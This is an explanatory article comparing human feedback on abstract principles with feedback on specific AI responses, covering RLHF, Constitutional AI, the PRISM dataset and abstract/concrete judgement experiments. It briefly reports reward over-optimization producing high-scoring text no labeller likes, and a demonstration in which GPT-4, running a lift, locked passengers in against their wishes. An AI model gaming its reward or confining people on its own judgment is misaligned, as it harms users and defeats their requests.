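# Human feedback on abstract value principles and on specific AI outputs

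## Two ways of asking people how an AI should behave

Developers who want to know how an AI model should behave can ask people in two ways. To give principle feedback, people propose, rate, rank or vote on general statements, such as "be honest" or "respect privacy". To give response feedback, they read a model's reply to a particular prompt and rate it, or pick the better of two replies.

One person's answers to the two kinds of question may not match. Suppose a man pastes the first chapter of his novel into a chatbot, mentions that it took him four years, and asks whether it is ready to send to literary agents. The chapter is not ready. One reply opens with a plain no and lists faults, such as flat dialogue and ten pages before anything happens. Another praises the setting, calls the chapter "nearly there" and suggests a tighter opening. A woman who agreed an hour ago that an assistant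 should be honest and kind now has to choose between the blunt reply and the gentle one. Her two principles don't determine which to choose, because she never had to say how much of one she would give up for the other.

### From a choice between responses to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to train a model on choices like hers. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) attributes its appeal to the fact that people can recognise acceptable behaviour far better than they can define it formally. Developers therefore show people examples of behaviour and ask them to judge it.

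*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail OpenAI's InstructGPT, the version that later accounts usually use as their template. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as labellers. Most of the prompts came from customers, and the labellers wrote some themselves. For each prompt, a labeller ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst, which yielded between six and 36 pairwise comparisons. Other developers ask for less at a time. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) compares several such labelling screens, the simplest of which shows two texts side by side and records which one the labeller prefers.

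The next step is to fit a reward model, a model that gives each response a number predicting how people would judge it. The engineers took a language model, removed the final layer that would have produced words, and had it output a single number. The Bradley-Terry formula connects those numbers to the labellers' choices:

P(A chosen over B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here A and B are two responses to the same prompt, r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for them, and P is the predicted probability that a person picks A. The sigmoid is the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which converts any difference t into a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5. If the gentle reply about the novel scores 1.5 and the blunt one 0.5, the difference is 1 and the formula predicts that about 73 people in 100 would choose the gentle reply. A difference of 2 would raise that to 88. Adding ten to both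 scores would not change the prediction, because it depends only on the difference between them. The scores therefore show how the gentle reply compares with the blunt one, but not whether it is any good.

Training fits the reward model to the recorded choices. Where a labeller preferred A to B, it adjusts the model's parameters to increase r(A) − r(B), which makes that choice more probable under the model. It does this by minimising the average of −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs.

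Any two labellers on OpenAI's team made the same choice about 73% of the time. When labellers disagree, the formula narrows the gap between the two responses' scores. This is harmless if the disagreement comes from carelessness, but if the labellers want different things, the fitted score is a compromise between them. Halpern and colleagues therefore treat the process as an election whose voting rule nobody chose. They show that with unlimited data and no constraints on the scores, the reward model ranks responses exactly as the Borda count does, by how often people on average prefer a response to a randomly drawn rival.

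Once the reward model exists, people no longer have to read every output. The language model responds to new prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT, without human labels), the reward model scores each response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting far from its starting version. The reward model only approximates the labellers' judgments, so a language model optimized too strongly for those scores can produce text that scores well but that no labeller would like.

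RLHF is now only one part of this late stage of training. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) places it alongside instruction tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics. According to Lambert, RLHF and its close relatives mostly contribute style and subtler preferences that are hard to quantify. He gives the example of a person panicking about a presentation the next day. A model might briskly advise them to stop overthinking, or it might offer sympathy before giving the advice.

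### From a list of principles to a trained model

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) also describes a different kind of human input, in which people supply high-level principles instead of choosing among outputs. Somebody proposes statements, a group may then rate, rank or vote on them, and the statements that remain form a list. A written list of principles that developers use to train or steer a model is called a constitution.

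A list does nothing until something applies it to responses, and in practice that something is another model. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic worked out the procedure: Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wrote 16 principles about avoiding harm. They then gave a language model a conversation, one principle drawn at random from the list, and two candidate responses marked A and B, and asked which response the principle favoured. One principle, for instance, points the model towards what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say. The probabilities that the model assigned to A and to B became the label for that pair. Judgements of this sort, by a model with principles to apply, are AI feedback. The researchers produced 182,831 such comparisons without a single human label for harmlessness, and from that point the steps are those of RLHF: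 fit a reward model to the comparisons, then train against it. (People still supplied the comparisons on helpfulness, 135,296 of them.)

Bai and colleagues saw an advantage in using principles that people can read. Anyone can read 16 principles, whereas RLHF typically uses tens of thousands of human labels, and no one can feasibly work out their combined effect. The drawback is that the model, rather than a person, interprets the principles. Someone who voted for "be kind" may never see how the model applied that principle in a reply to a hopeful novelist.

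A constitution also leaves open whose views count. The Anthropic team chose its principles for research purposes, in what it called a fairly ad hoc way, and thought a wider set of stakeholders should redo them. Conitzer and colleagues point out that even when many people have a say, someone still has to combine their conflicting views into one list, much as a reward model combines conflicting choices into one score.

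### The rungs between a value and a response

Feedback ranges from abstract to concrete, and much of it falls in between. The novelist's chapter can illustrate each level.

| Rung | What it is | For the novelist's chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Value | A name for something worth having | Honesty |
| Principle | A general statement of how a model should behave, meant to cover many prompts | "Be honest with users about their work." |
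| Rule | A statement definite enough that a reader can check whether a response broke it | "If a user asks whether work is ready, answer yes or no." |
| Rubric item | One criterion on a checklist for scoring responses, often written for a single prompt | "States that the chapter is not ready for agents." |
| Case | A described situation on which a person judges what should be done | A first-time author, four years' work, a weak chapter: should the assistant tell him? |
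| Response | One concrete output of a model to one prompt | The full text of the blunt reply |

Researchers collect human judgements at several of these levels. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes feedback that compares two responses from feedback that applies a written rule to one response and scores how far it violates that rule. For *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), ten annotators per scenario read a description of a situation and picked the better of two actions, or a neutral option if neither was better. These judgements are about quite specific cases, but they don't depend on whether annotators like a chatbot's prose.

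The two ways of asking also overlap. OpenAI's detailed written instructions told labellers to prioritise helpfulness when producing training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness when evaluating the finished models. Labellers gave each response an overall grade and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. OpenAI's principles therefore shaped their feedback on specific responses. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), by contrast, instructed 3,603 annotators in five countries to rank responses solely by their own opinion. The two datasets therefore measure different things, though both consist of human preferences over responses.

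### Four differences that usually come bundled

A typical question about principles differs from a typical question about responses in at least four ways, and only one of them is how general the wording is. So when people's principles and choices disagree, abstraction may not be the reason.

The obvious difference between the two ways of asking is the wording. A general question might be "Should an assistant be honest?", while a specific one includes details of a case, as in "Should it tell this man that his chapter is not ready?"

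The number of prompts an answer covers is separate from how specific its wording is, though the two are easily confused. "Never give a medicine dose without naming the source" is quite specific, yet it applies to thousands of conversations. A checklist item written for a single prompt, such as "The reply is kind", can be as vague as most principles and still apply to only one conversation. Someone answering for thousands of conversations may reasonably tolerate a bad result in a few of them, but she has no reason to tolerate one when her answer covers a single conversation.

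People's answers may also depend on when researchers ask the question. A person who states her priorities before seeing any output has to imagine what the outputs will be like, and she may imagine them badly if she has never used a chatbot. A researcher could ask her the same general question, in the same words, just after she has read a blunt reply.

The last difference is whether people judge a thing alone or against an alternative. Someone given one slider for honesty and another for kindness can push both to the top, but choosing between two replies makes them give something up. This difference isn't necessarily tied to abstraction either, since researchers can have people rank principles against each other or rate responses one at a time. Conitzer and colleagues list what people judge (single responses, whole dialogues, long-term interactions or guiding principles) separately from how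 they express the judgement (approval, comparison, ranking, rating or free text), and most combinations are possible.

Many studies nonetheless vary several of the four at once. An ordinary survey about AI values uses general wording, covers all prompts, comes before any output and asks about each item separately, while an ordinary comparison task does the opposite on all four. Abstraction therefore may not be the cause of a gap between the two sets of answers. To show that it is, a researcher would have to change only the wording, for example by asking about honesty in general and about honesty to a series of different novelists, without showing a model output or offering a competing option in either question.

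Much of the evidence comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), for which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers, born in 75 countries, in November and December 2023. Participants first filled in a survey. They used sliders to mark how far they agreed that it is important for an AI language model to be factual, safe, creative and so on, and they wrote a short "constitution" for an AI in their own words, which the follow-up *PRISM-X* (2026) puts at two to five sentences. They then held about six conversations each with models drawn from a pool of 21. Two were on anything they liked, two on something that mattered to them and two on something controversial. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", without seeing the underlying score from 1 to 100. The top-rated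 model carried on the conversation. The researchers told the models to keep responses to 50 words or fewer, partly so that length would not sway the ratings. The sample includes groups of 300 matched to the census in the United Kingdom and the United States, but it leans white, Western and educated, and the models date from 2023. Other researchers have since reused the data. For example, participants in *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) heard some of the conversations as speech, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) sorts PRISM ratings by whether they could reflect a real preference.

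PRISM's importance sliders and its ratings of responses differ on all four counts. Participants filled in the sliders once, before their first conversation, and the items were worded generally, applied to any prompt and involved no comparison between answers. They rated specific responses to one prompt at a time, after reading them, with competing answers on the same screen. The sliders also record how much an attribute matters, while the ratings record how good an answer is. To relate the two, an analyst has to estimate how strongly an attribute such as factuality is associated with high ratings, which requires a measure of how factual each answer was. PRISM partly connects them through questions after each conversation, in which participants scored their top-rated opening answer on most of the same attributes and then said how much each attribute had counted in choosing it over the others.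 These questions keep the attribute the same but change the wording, coverage and timing.

In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) offer four explanations, which may overlap, for a weak link between what PRISM's participants called important and what they rated highly. People may have little insight into what drives their own ratings. The analyst's measure of an attribute may not match what participants meant by its name. Averaging, or the general quality of some models, may distort the apparent link. What people want may also shift from one request to the next, so that no single statement of priorities could capture it. Kirk and colleagues, who had already found the correlation weak, suggested that the conversations, the models or the task design might be responsible.

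## What a principle leaves open and what a comparison leaves open

A little arithmetic shows how much each kind of feedback settles. Take the novelist whose chapter isn't ready, and suppose somebody scores the two replies from 0 to 1 on honesty and on kindness. The blunt reply, A, gets 0.9 for honesty and 0.4 for kindness, and the gentle reply, B, gets 0.5 and 0.9. Suppose also that the woman choosing between them adds up each reply's scores, after multiplying each one by a weight for how much she cares about that value. If h is her weight on honesty and k her weight on kindness, she prefers A when

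0.9h + 0.4k > 0.5h + 0.9k

This simplifies to 0.4h > 0.5k, so A wins only if h is more than 1.25 times k.

A survey now asks her how important the two values are, and she rates both 5 out of 5. These ratings don't show how she weighs one value against the other, because a 5 only means that she thinks the value is very important. If she weights them equally, B wins narrowly, by 1.4 to 1.3. If she cares twice as much about honesty, A wins, and she might still have rated both values 5. Even if she had rated honesty 5 and kindness 4, using those ratings as weights would leave the replies exactly tied.

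If she instead picks A, we learn only that h is more than 1.25 times k. The ratio could be 1.3 or 10. A second choice can narrow the range, for example between C, which scores 0.8 for honesty and 0.3 for kindness, and D, which scores 0.6 and 0.9. She would pick C only if h were more than three times k, so if she picks D, her ratio is between 1.25 and 3. With enough well-chosen pairs, an analyst could estimate the ratio quite closely.

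All this assumes the analyst knows which features of the replies mattered to her. Suppose A is also longer, with a length score of 0.9 against 0.5 for B, and call her weight on length l. She then prefers A when h + l is more than 1.25 times k. A woman who gives honesty no weight but assumes that long replies are thorough can make the same choice, and raters do lean towards length. More pairs won't help if the gap in length always equals the gap in honesty, because then only the sum h + l affects her choices. The analyst needs a pair in which the more honest reply is shorter.

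### Vague words

The scores in the example could also differ between readers. One reader may find "nearly there" tactful, while another calls it a lie and gives B only 0.1 for honesty. With that score, A wins whenever h is more than 0.625 times k, including when the weights are equal. Two people can therefore endorse "be honest", care about honesty equally and still choose different replies, because they mean different things by the word.

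Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *The Empty Signifier Problem*, see the same problem in the word "alignment". They borrow the term "empty signifier" from the political theorist Ernesto Laclau for a word with no fixed referent, which different groups can rally behind because each supplies its own meaning. Hardly anyone objects to AI that is "aligned with human values", but researchers have used the word for matching people's wants, their intentions, their goals or their norms of communication. The agreement lasts only as long as the word stays abstract. Anyone who builds a training dataset has to decide which behaviours count and how to measure them, and those decisions favour one group's interpretation over others.

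Naming a trait doesn't necessarily fix what it means. Kirk and colleagues therefore ask dataset builders to report separately whether they asked about specific traits or just which output is better, and whether they defined their terms or left that to the annotators. In its early work, Anthropic named the traits "helpful" and "harmless" but mostly let its crowdworkers interpret them. In its summarisation work, OpenAI asked broadly which summary was best, but explained at length what makes a summary good. Kirk and colleagues classified these projects by their own reading and admit that the borderlines are debatable. They also expect people to disagree less about extreme cases than marginal ones. Some terms, such as "length", barely need a definition because few people would argue about what they mean.

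In constitutional training, a model interprets the principles. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model told to "minimize harm" might count only physical injury, or might include hurt feelings and damaged reputations, and might switch between the two unpredictably. In one of the paper's demonstrations, GPT-4 operated a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. A passenger told GPT-4 that a deadly virus was spreading and that everyone had to stay where they were. When a couple got in and asked for the lobby, GPT-4 locked them in the lift for their own safety. It later let them out, reasoning that holding them longer might do more harm than good. The wording of the law allowed both decisions, though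 a single conversation can't show how often this happens.

Vagueness also makes agreement easier to reach. He et al. note that legislators can pass an ambiguous statute more easily because each can vote for the meaning they prefer. The same could happen when people vote on principles for an AI. Strong support for "be kind" may include people who would disagree about what to tell the novelist, and readers of the vote count could not see that disagreement.

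Better drafting helps up to a point. In tests on 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a dataset of real chatbot conversations, He and colleagues found that rewriting ambiguous rules and adding instructions on how to interpret them each made a panel of interpreters more consistent in judging whether a response complied. Consistent interpreters can still agree on a reading that the people who chose the rule never intended. Such measures also can't remove all ambiguity, because rules of interpretation are themselves written in general terms and need interpreting too, as the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed out in a passage that Caputo's *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) cites. Caputo therefore proposes adding a set of human decisions on varied cases to illustrate what the principles mean.

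He and colleagues acknowledge that lawmakers who can't foresee every situation may sensibly prefer a broad, vague standard to a rigid rule. But in a legal system, courts, precedents and appeals limit how such a standard is interpreted, and He and colleagues argue that constitutional training has nothing comparable.

### Principles that favour different responses

Even if everybody agreed on what honesty and kindness mean, and on the scores, the choice between A and B would still depend on the ratio of the weights. A list of principles usually contains no weights, so whoever judges a response has to supply them. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) calls this latitude "alignment discretion", by analogy with the discretion of judges, and proposes a way to measure it.

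They start from what they call a principle-specific preference. Given a prompt, two responses and one principle, this is simply a verdict on which response adheres better to that principle, with "neither" as a possible answer. Such verdicts can be more objective than a general verdict on which response is better. For a principle like "maximise length", counting characters is enough. With a whole list of principles, every pair of responses falls into one of three classes. Here is how they would work with the list "be honest", "be kind" and "use British spelling":

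- Conflict: at least two principles favour different responses. The blunt reply and the gentle reply to the novelist are a conflict.
- Consensus: at least one principle favours a response, and none favours the other. If the second response is the blunt reply with an insult added, kindness favours the version without the insult and the other two principles are indifferent.
- Indifference: no principle favours either response, as when two gentle replies differ by one synonym.

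An annotator has to use discretion in cases of conflict or indifference. In cases of consensus, the principles already determine the answer, so Buyl and colleagues treat a choice against it as arbitrary. Their measure, discretion arbitrariness, is the share of consensus pairs, among those where the annotator stated a preference, in which the annotator chose the response that the principles disfavoured.

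Conflicts reveal something about priorities. For any two principles, the researchers take the pairs on which those principles disagree and count how often the annotator sides with each. They call the resulting share principle supremacy. From these shares they fit a priority score w for every principle, so that

P(annotator sides with c over c′) = sigmoid(w(c) − w(c′))

where c and c′ are two principles in conflict. This is the formula behind the reward model, with principles in place of responses. It recovers from people's choices some of what the woman's two ratings of 5 left out.

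The researchers applied these measures to two public datasets of human choices about safety: the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF, with 2,354 test pairs, and PKU-SafeRLHF, with 16,422. Neither dataset came with a full list of the principles behind it, so they borrowed 21 statements that had seeded a public exercise on principles for AI, such as "The AI should be as helpful to the user as possible." GPT-4o then judged each pair by each principle.

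The principles conflicted in roughly 15–20% of pairs. In one pair, a user asked how to convince a friend to adopt atheism. One response offered to explore how belief in God might be good for the friend, and the other asked how the user wanted to approach the conversation. GPT-4o judged the first better at balancing both sides and avoiding harm, and the second better at being helpful and obedient. The human annotator chose the first. Across the HH-RLHF conflicts, annotators gave the highest priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. Being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech ranked near the bottom, as expected in data that Anthropic collected to make a model less harmful. Annotators did not favor any principle in all of its conflicts.

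Annotators also often went against a consensus, doing so in 28.9% of the consensus pairs in HH-RLHF. In PKU-SafeRLHF, where annotators answered several questions about the same responses, the figure was 14.4% for their general preference, 14.0% for which response was safer and 20.0% for which was more helpful.

Buyl and colleagues conclude that annotators often use their discretion arbitrarily, and compare today's alignment process to a kangaroo court. Claims this strong are hard to support with these numbers.

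One principle is enough to make a consensus, and each of the 21 favoured neither response in more than half of the pairs, so an annotator may have gone against a single marginal principle for the sake of something the list leaves out. Nobody had asked the annotators to follow this list. GPT-4o's verdicts also define the consensus. When the researchers tested GPT-4o as an annotator, it departed from the consensus less than 1% of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 9.3% of HH-RLHF pairs and DeepSeek-V3 in 15.6%. Ordinary disagreement between people may account for much of the rest. Any two of OpenAI's labellers for InstructGPT disagreed on about 27% of pairs, though on different material. Buyl and colleagues list the borrowed principles and the reliance on GPT-4o as limitations.

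Adding principles to a constitution reduces indifference but probably creates more conflict. Making the principles more specific reduces conflict but leaves more pairs of outputs to which none of them applies. A developer therefore can't remove discretion just by editing the constitution.

The team also checked whether the annotators' priorities carried over into trained models by counting how many pairs of principles each model ranked in the opposite order. Two reward models trained on HH-RLHF reversed 14.3% and 20.5% of the pairs. The language models then trained against those reward models reversed 71.2% and 43.9%, about as many as before the training. The annotators' priorities seem to have carried over to the reward models but not to the language models. However, the researchers measured the language models' priorities by asking them which of two responses was better, not by looking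 at what they wrote. The worse of the two language models went against the consensus in about two-thirds of HH-RLHF response pairs, more often than chance, so it may just have been bad at comparing responses.

The specifications companies write for how their models should behave leave similar gaps. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested twelve leading models on more than 300,000 scenarios that each forced a choice between values. Where the models disagreed strongly, they violated the specification 5 to 13 times as often. The researchers attribute this to contradictions between principles, ambiguous wording and guidance too coarse to tell a better response from a worse one. Disagreement alone wouldn't prove that the specification is at fault, since models from different families also differ in their training, but it does show developers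 which parts of the specification to check.

### One choice, several possible reasons

A comparison, by contrast, shows which response a person prefers but not why. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from HelpSteer2, a public dataset in which annotators compared responses and wrote down their reasons. A user had typed the nonsense sentence "I have a flurk in my glooben!" The first response apologised for not speaking "whatever language that is" and asked the user to rephrase in English. The second said that it was there for positive and respectful conversation, named the two words it didn't understand and asked for more context. The annotator slightly preferred the second.

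The annotator wrote that they preferred the second response for its tone. They found the first "a little snarky", and its request for English seemed dismissive, while the second was more open to what might have been a playful message. Without that explanation, a reader could easily guess that the second response won because it was more detailed, since it identified exactly which words were the problem.

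The guess and the stated reason lead to different principles, "be detailed" and "don't be dismissive". Both favour the same response here, but they would favour different ones if the choice were between a short, warm reply and a long, curt one. If a developer fits a reward model to many pairs like the first, the model may learn to reward detail, and a novelist could get a longer list of faults when the annotators wanted a gentler one.

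Annotators' written reasons narrow down which principles could explain their choices, and Bell and colleagues use these reasons to derive principles from choices. They concede that several different sets of principles may still explain the same choices equally well, and they consider this inherent in working backwards from annotations. A written reason is also only the annotator's own account of the choice.

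### Harms that seldom come up

A comparison can also reveal nothing about how much a person cares about a value. If the woman's sum also included safety, and both replies to the novelist scored 0.95 on it, the safety terms would cancel. She would make the same choice whether she gave safety no weight or a hundred times the weight of kindness.

Bell and colleagues argue that people's reactions to a model's responses will rarely reveal a principle the model already follows. They add that ordinary conversation seldom touches on rare but serious harms, and that annotators may never see a prompt about the things that worry them most. Someone writing a general statement can name a harm without having seen a model cause it. For example, one PRISM participant asked for an AI that would not produce vile or unethical responses. The participant would seldom have seen such responses from a model that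 developers had already trained to avoid them.

This limit comes from which responses people get to see, not from comparison itself. Developers can write prompts that provoke harmful output and ask people to judge the results, and PKU-SafeRLHF covers 19 categories of harm. But the developer then has to think of the harms beforehand, much as someone writing a principle does. Open-ended comparisons have an advantage when nobody has thought of the problem, since Kirk and colleagues note that a broad question about which output is better can turn up "unknown unknowns".

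To see whether the two sources emphasise different things, Bell and colleagues counted keywords in the reasons HelpSteer2 annotators wrote for their choices and in the statements PRISM participants wrote before talking to any model. Each percentage is the share of texts with at least one keyword for the theme.

| Theme | Some of the keywords | HelpSteer2 reasons | PRISM statements |
|---|---|---|---|
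| Directness | concise, straightforward, to the point | 14.2% | 8.3% |
| Factuality | accurate, correct, evidence | 25.1% | 33.1% |
| Ethics | responsible, harmful, privacy | 1.8% | 9.1% |
| Safety | safety, harm, violent | 2.5% | 10.7% |
| Fairness | bias, stereotype, equity | 0.7% | 11.5% |
| Tone | polite, friendly, kind | 3.6% | 25.5% |

The figures for safety and fairness fit the coverage argument. Safety words appeared about four times as often in the general statements, and fairness words about 16 times as often. The argument explains tone less well, because every reply has a tone and the choice about the flurk depended on it. Perhaps both responses in a pair are usually polite enough that tone doesn't separate them. But the two groups also had different tasks. HelpSteer2 annotators were justifying a choice between two texts, and at least one of them organised the justification under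 "Helpfulness" and "Clarity", while PRISM participants were describing how an AI ought to behave in general.

The keywords are crude as well. "Harm" counts towards safety but "harmful" towards ethics. A PRISM participant who didn't want "any kind of" medical advice would count as mentioning tone, while an annotator who called a response snarky without using any of the listed words would not. Different people wrote the two sets of texts, so some of the gap may come from who they were. Bell and colleagues suggest collecting general values and reasons for particular choices from the same population. That would address the difference in people but not the differences in task and wording.

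## Experiments that put the same question abstractly and concretely

An experiment can remove the differences in people and task that complicate the keyword counts. Researchers randomly assign participants from one pool to an abstract or a concrete version of a question and compare the answers. Philosophers and psychologists have mostly used this design for questions about blame and the law. They often find an abstract/concrete effect, in which people judge an issue differently when it is described in general terms than when it is presented as a specific case.

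A description can be abstract in more than one way. *Words Matter*, on how lawyers' language affects jurors, contrasts "Leah is aggressive" with "Leah punched Claire". Both sentences are about Leah, but only the second describes something a witness could have seen. Other experiments change whom the description is about. In *The effect of abstract versus concrete framing on judgments*, the abstract description of a delusion says that people come up with strange beliefs and hold them without evidence, while the concrete one says that Jenny has come to believe the man next door is her husband. Across five experiments, people thought behaviour had less of a biological basis when they read about a particular person, so the effect isn't confined to moral questions.

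### Responsibility in a deterministic world

The best-known experiment concerns an old philosophical dispute over whether people can be fully morally responsible for what they do if determinism is true. Determinism is the view that earlier events and the laws of nature make everything that happens inevitable. Compatibilists hold that people can still be fully responsible, and incompatibilists disagree.

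Nichols and Knobe (2007), in *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*, asked undergraduates at the University of Utah to imagine two universes. In Universe A, earlier events completely cause everything, including every human decision. If John has French fries for lunch there, given the past, he had to choose them. Universe B is the same except that the past does not completely cause human decisions, so Mary, who also chose fries, could have chosen something else. More than 90% of the students thought Universe B was more like ours.

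Some students then answered the abstract question of whether anyone in Universe A could be fully morally responsible for what they do, and 86% said no. Others read about Bill, who lives in Universe A and wants to be with his secretary. He plants a device that sets the family home on fire, killing his wife and three children. In this group, 72% said Bill was fully morally responsible.

If Bill is fully responsible, then full responsibility is possible in Universe A, but only 14% of the first group accepted that it is. If one group had answered both questions in these proportions, at least 58% of its members would have contradicted themselves.

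The two questions differed in more than concreteness. Bill's story is long, and some readers may have forgotten that he lives in a deterministic universe. The abstract question was also about what is possible, while the other was about what is the case. Nichols and Knobe therefore tried a version stating only that Bill stabs his wife and children to death to be with his secretary, and asked whether it is *possible* that he is fully responsible. 50% said yes. The gap shrank from 58 points to 36, so the length of the story or the phrasing of the question may explain part of the original gap, but the remainder is large.

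Both groups read the same description of determinism, so the description can't easily explain the gap. A different description might have raised or lowered both figures. An earlier experiment, for instance, described a supercomputer that predicts a bank robbery 20 years before the robber's birth, and 83% of participants still blamed the robber. Later studies found the same split between abstract and concrete questions, and Florian Cova and colleagues replicated some of them in a multi-laboratory project on experimental philosophy.

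### Whether emotion explains the gap

Nichols and Knobe suspected that people's feelings about Bill produced the compatibilist answers. They cite an economic game in which players who had cooperated could penalise one who hadn't. The cooperators picked that player by drawing a number from an envelope, and nobody knew whose number was whose. Those who drew the number before setting the penalty, and so were punishing a particular person, chose a harsher penalty and reported more anger than those who set the penalty first.

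To separate emotion from concreteness, Nichols and Knobe ran a further experiment in which every question was concrete. Some students read about Bill, who stalks and rapes a stranger, as he has done many times before. Others read about Mark, who cheats on his taxes, also as he has done many times before. In Universe A, a clear majority said the rapist could be fully responsible, while most said the tax cheat could not. In Universe B, most students in both groups said the man they read about could be fully responsible.

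So describing a particular act by a particular man isn't enough to make people give the compatibilist answer. But emotion may not be the whole explanation, because rape and tax fraud also differ in seriousness, and only rape has a victim whom the reader can picture. The students may have been responding to those differences rather than to their own anger. The experiment also had no abstract condition, so it can't show how much of the original gap emotion accounts for.

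Nichols and Knobe offer three possible explanations for the answers about Bill. Strong feelings may stop people from applying a theory of responsibility that they hold. Or people may ordinarily rely on feelings to assign responsibility and make little use of the theory outside philosophy seminars. Or they may have a separate, unemotional process that works only on particular cases. The tax-fraud result counts against the third explanation. Nichols and Knobe lean towards the first, partly because another experiment had shown that watching a film of a bully made people assign more responsibility in unrelated stories. In support of the second, they mention that people with impaired emotional processing sometimes give bizarre answers to moral questions. How much trust each verdict deserves depends on which explanation is right, but people could sincerely hold either verdict under any of the three.

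Later evidence fits the emotional account poorly. Cova and colleagues reported in 2012 that patients with the behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia, a disease that often blunts emotion, were still compatibilists. In *Experimental philosophy and the problem of free will*, Nichols (2011) treated the cause of people's conflicting answers as an open question.

### Judges, rules and human dignity

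A court faces the same choice when it can either settle a general question or decide one person's case. Struchiner and Hannikainen (2016), in *A insustentável leveza do ser*, compare a legal system to a camera. Clear rules are like the automatic settings, which are quick and work well most of the time. A judge can switch to broad principles, the manual mode, when the rules don't settle a case or lead to a result that seems wrong.

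They argue that judges in Brazil most often switch to manual by appealing to human dignity. Their example is a 2003 case about a man who was going blind from a genetic disease and wanted the state to pay for treatment in Cuba. The public health system's rules didn't cover the treatment, and the Brazilian ophthalmology council thought it ineffective. Two of the judges still sided with him, and both invoked dignity.

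In *Legal decision-making and the abstract/concrete paradox*, Struchiner, de Almeida and Hannikainen (2020) tested whether describing an issue abstractly or concretely affects legal decisions. Across several experiments, both lay people and professional judges sometimes reached one conclusion about a concrete case and the opposite conclusion about the underlying issue in the abstract. This happened with both broad principles, such as human dignity, and narrow rules.

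In a follow-up in Poland, researchers adapted four of the Brazilian scenarios and gave them to 72 judges, 183 law students and 86 other undergraduates. In each scenario, an official body had decided against someone, and participants said whether a court should overturn the decision. Each participant read all four scenarios at one of three levels. The table uses the medicine scenario as an example, but the percentages are estimates across all four scenarios and all participants.

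| Version | What participants read | Would overturn the decision |
|---|---|---|
| General | The state pays only for listed drugs unless the health minister agrees to an exception. Should courts overturn a refusal when a drug is necessary to cure someone? | 36% |
| Particular, without names | A woman needs an unlisted drug that she can't afford. The minister has refused to pay, and she sues. | 44% |
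| Particular, with names | The same story, with her name, age and home town and the names of the disease and the drug. | 48% |

Both particular versions differed reliably from the general one. Two-thirds of the 12-point gap appears between the first version and the second, which differ both in description and in how many cases the answer covers. Someone answering the general question sets a policy for every patient who is refused a necessary drug, not just for one woman. Only the step from the second version to the third isolates the effect of legally irrelevant detail, and it adds just four points.

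In an experiment, Lewinsohn-Zamir, Ritov and Kogut asked some undergraduates to act as policy-makers and others to act as decision-makers. The policy-makers read a general description of a civil dispute and chose a remedy for all future disputes of that kind. The decision-makers chose a remedy for one detailed dispute with named parties, and were consistently more lenient towards the person who had caused the injury. A person writing a principle for an AI is in much the same position as the policy-makers.

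The Polish researchers had expected legal training to reduce the effect. Polish judges have a reputation for keeping to the letter of the law, while Brazilian judges depart from it more freely, and a survey of 133 legal scholars in the two countries broadly confirmed this. Yet the effect was no smaller in Poland than in Brazil, and no smaller among judges than among students or lay people. The results for judges alone are less certain because there were only 72 of them, spread over three versions. Judges who read the case without names gave reliably different answers from those who read the general version, but judges who read the case with names did not.

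Reading about a particular person moved people towards a restriction in scenarios about human dignity, but towards an exception in scenarios about rules. One dignity scenario drew on the real case of a man with dwarfism whom the French authorities stopped from earning his living in "dwarf-tossing" contests. Human dignity could mean that the state should respect his choice, or that it may stop him from demeaning himself. In the Brazilian experiments, people leaned towards respecting choice when the question was general and towards protection when they read about a particular man. In the scenarios about rules, they were more willing to set aside the literal wording for a particular person. Both results may reflect concern for the person described.

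Evidence about empathy only partly supports that reading. Struchiner and colleagues found the largest effect among people who scored high on a measure of empathy as a lasting trait. In Poland, more empathic participants were somewhat more willing to overturn the official decision, but this held about equally at all three levels, so empathy didn't explain the gap between the levels. *Rape Myths and Verdict Systems*, a study of juries in Scotland, found no evidence that the supposedly more concrete verdicts "proven" and "not proven" made people more empathetic towards the complainer than "guilty" and "not guilty" did. However, changing a verdict's name is a much weaker manipulation than telling somebody's story.

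Struchiner and colleagues also tested whether people would stand by the discrepancy once they noticed it. Participants judged the abstract and concrete versions together or one after the other, so they could make their answers consistent if they considered the gap a mistake, or leave them different if they thought the case was a justified exception. The results varied between lay people and experts, and between the first, exploratory studies and the later ones meant to confirm them. According to the Polish team's account of this work, legally trained participants preferred to be consistent when they considered both versions at once, but the mixed results make it hard to say that reflection reliably favours either level.

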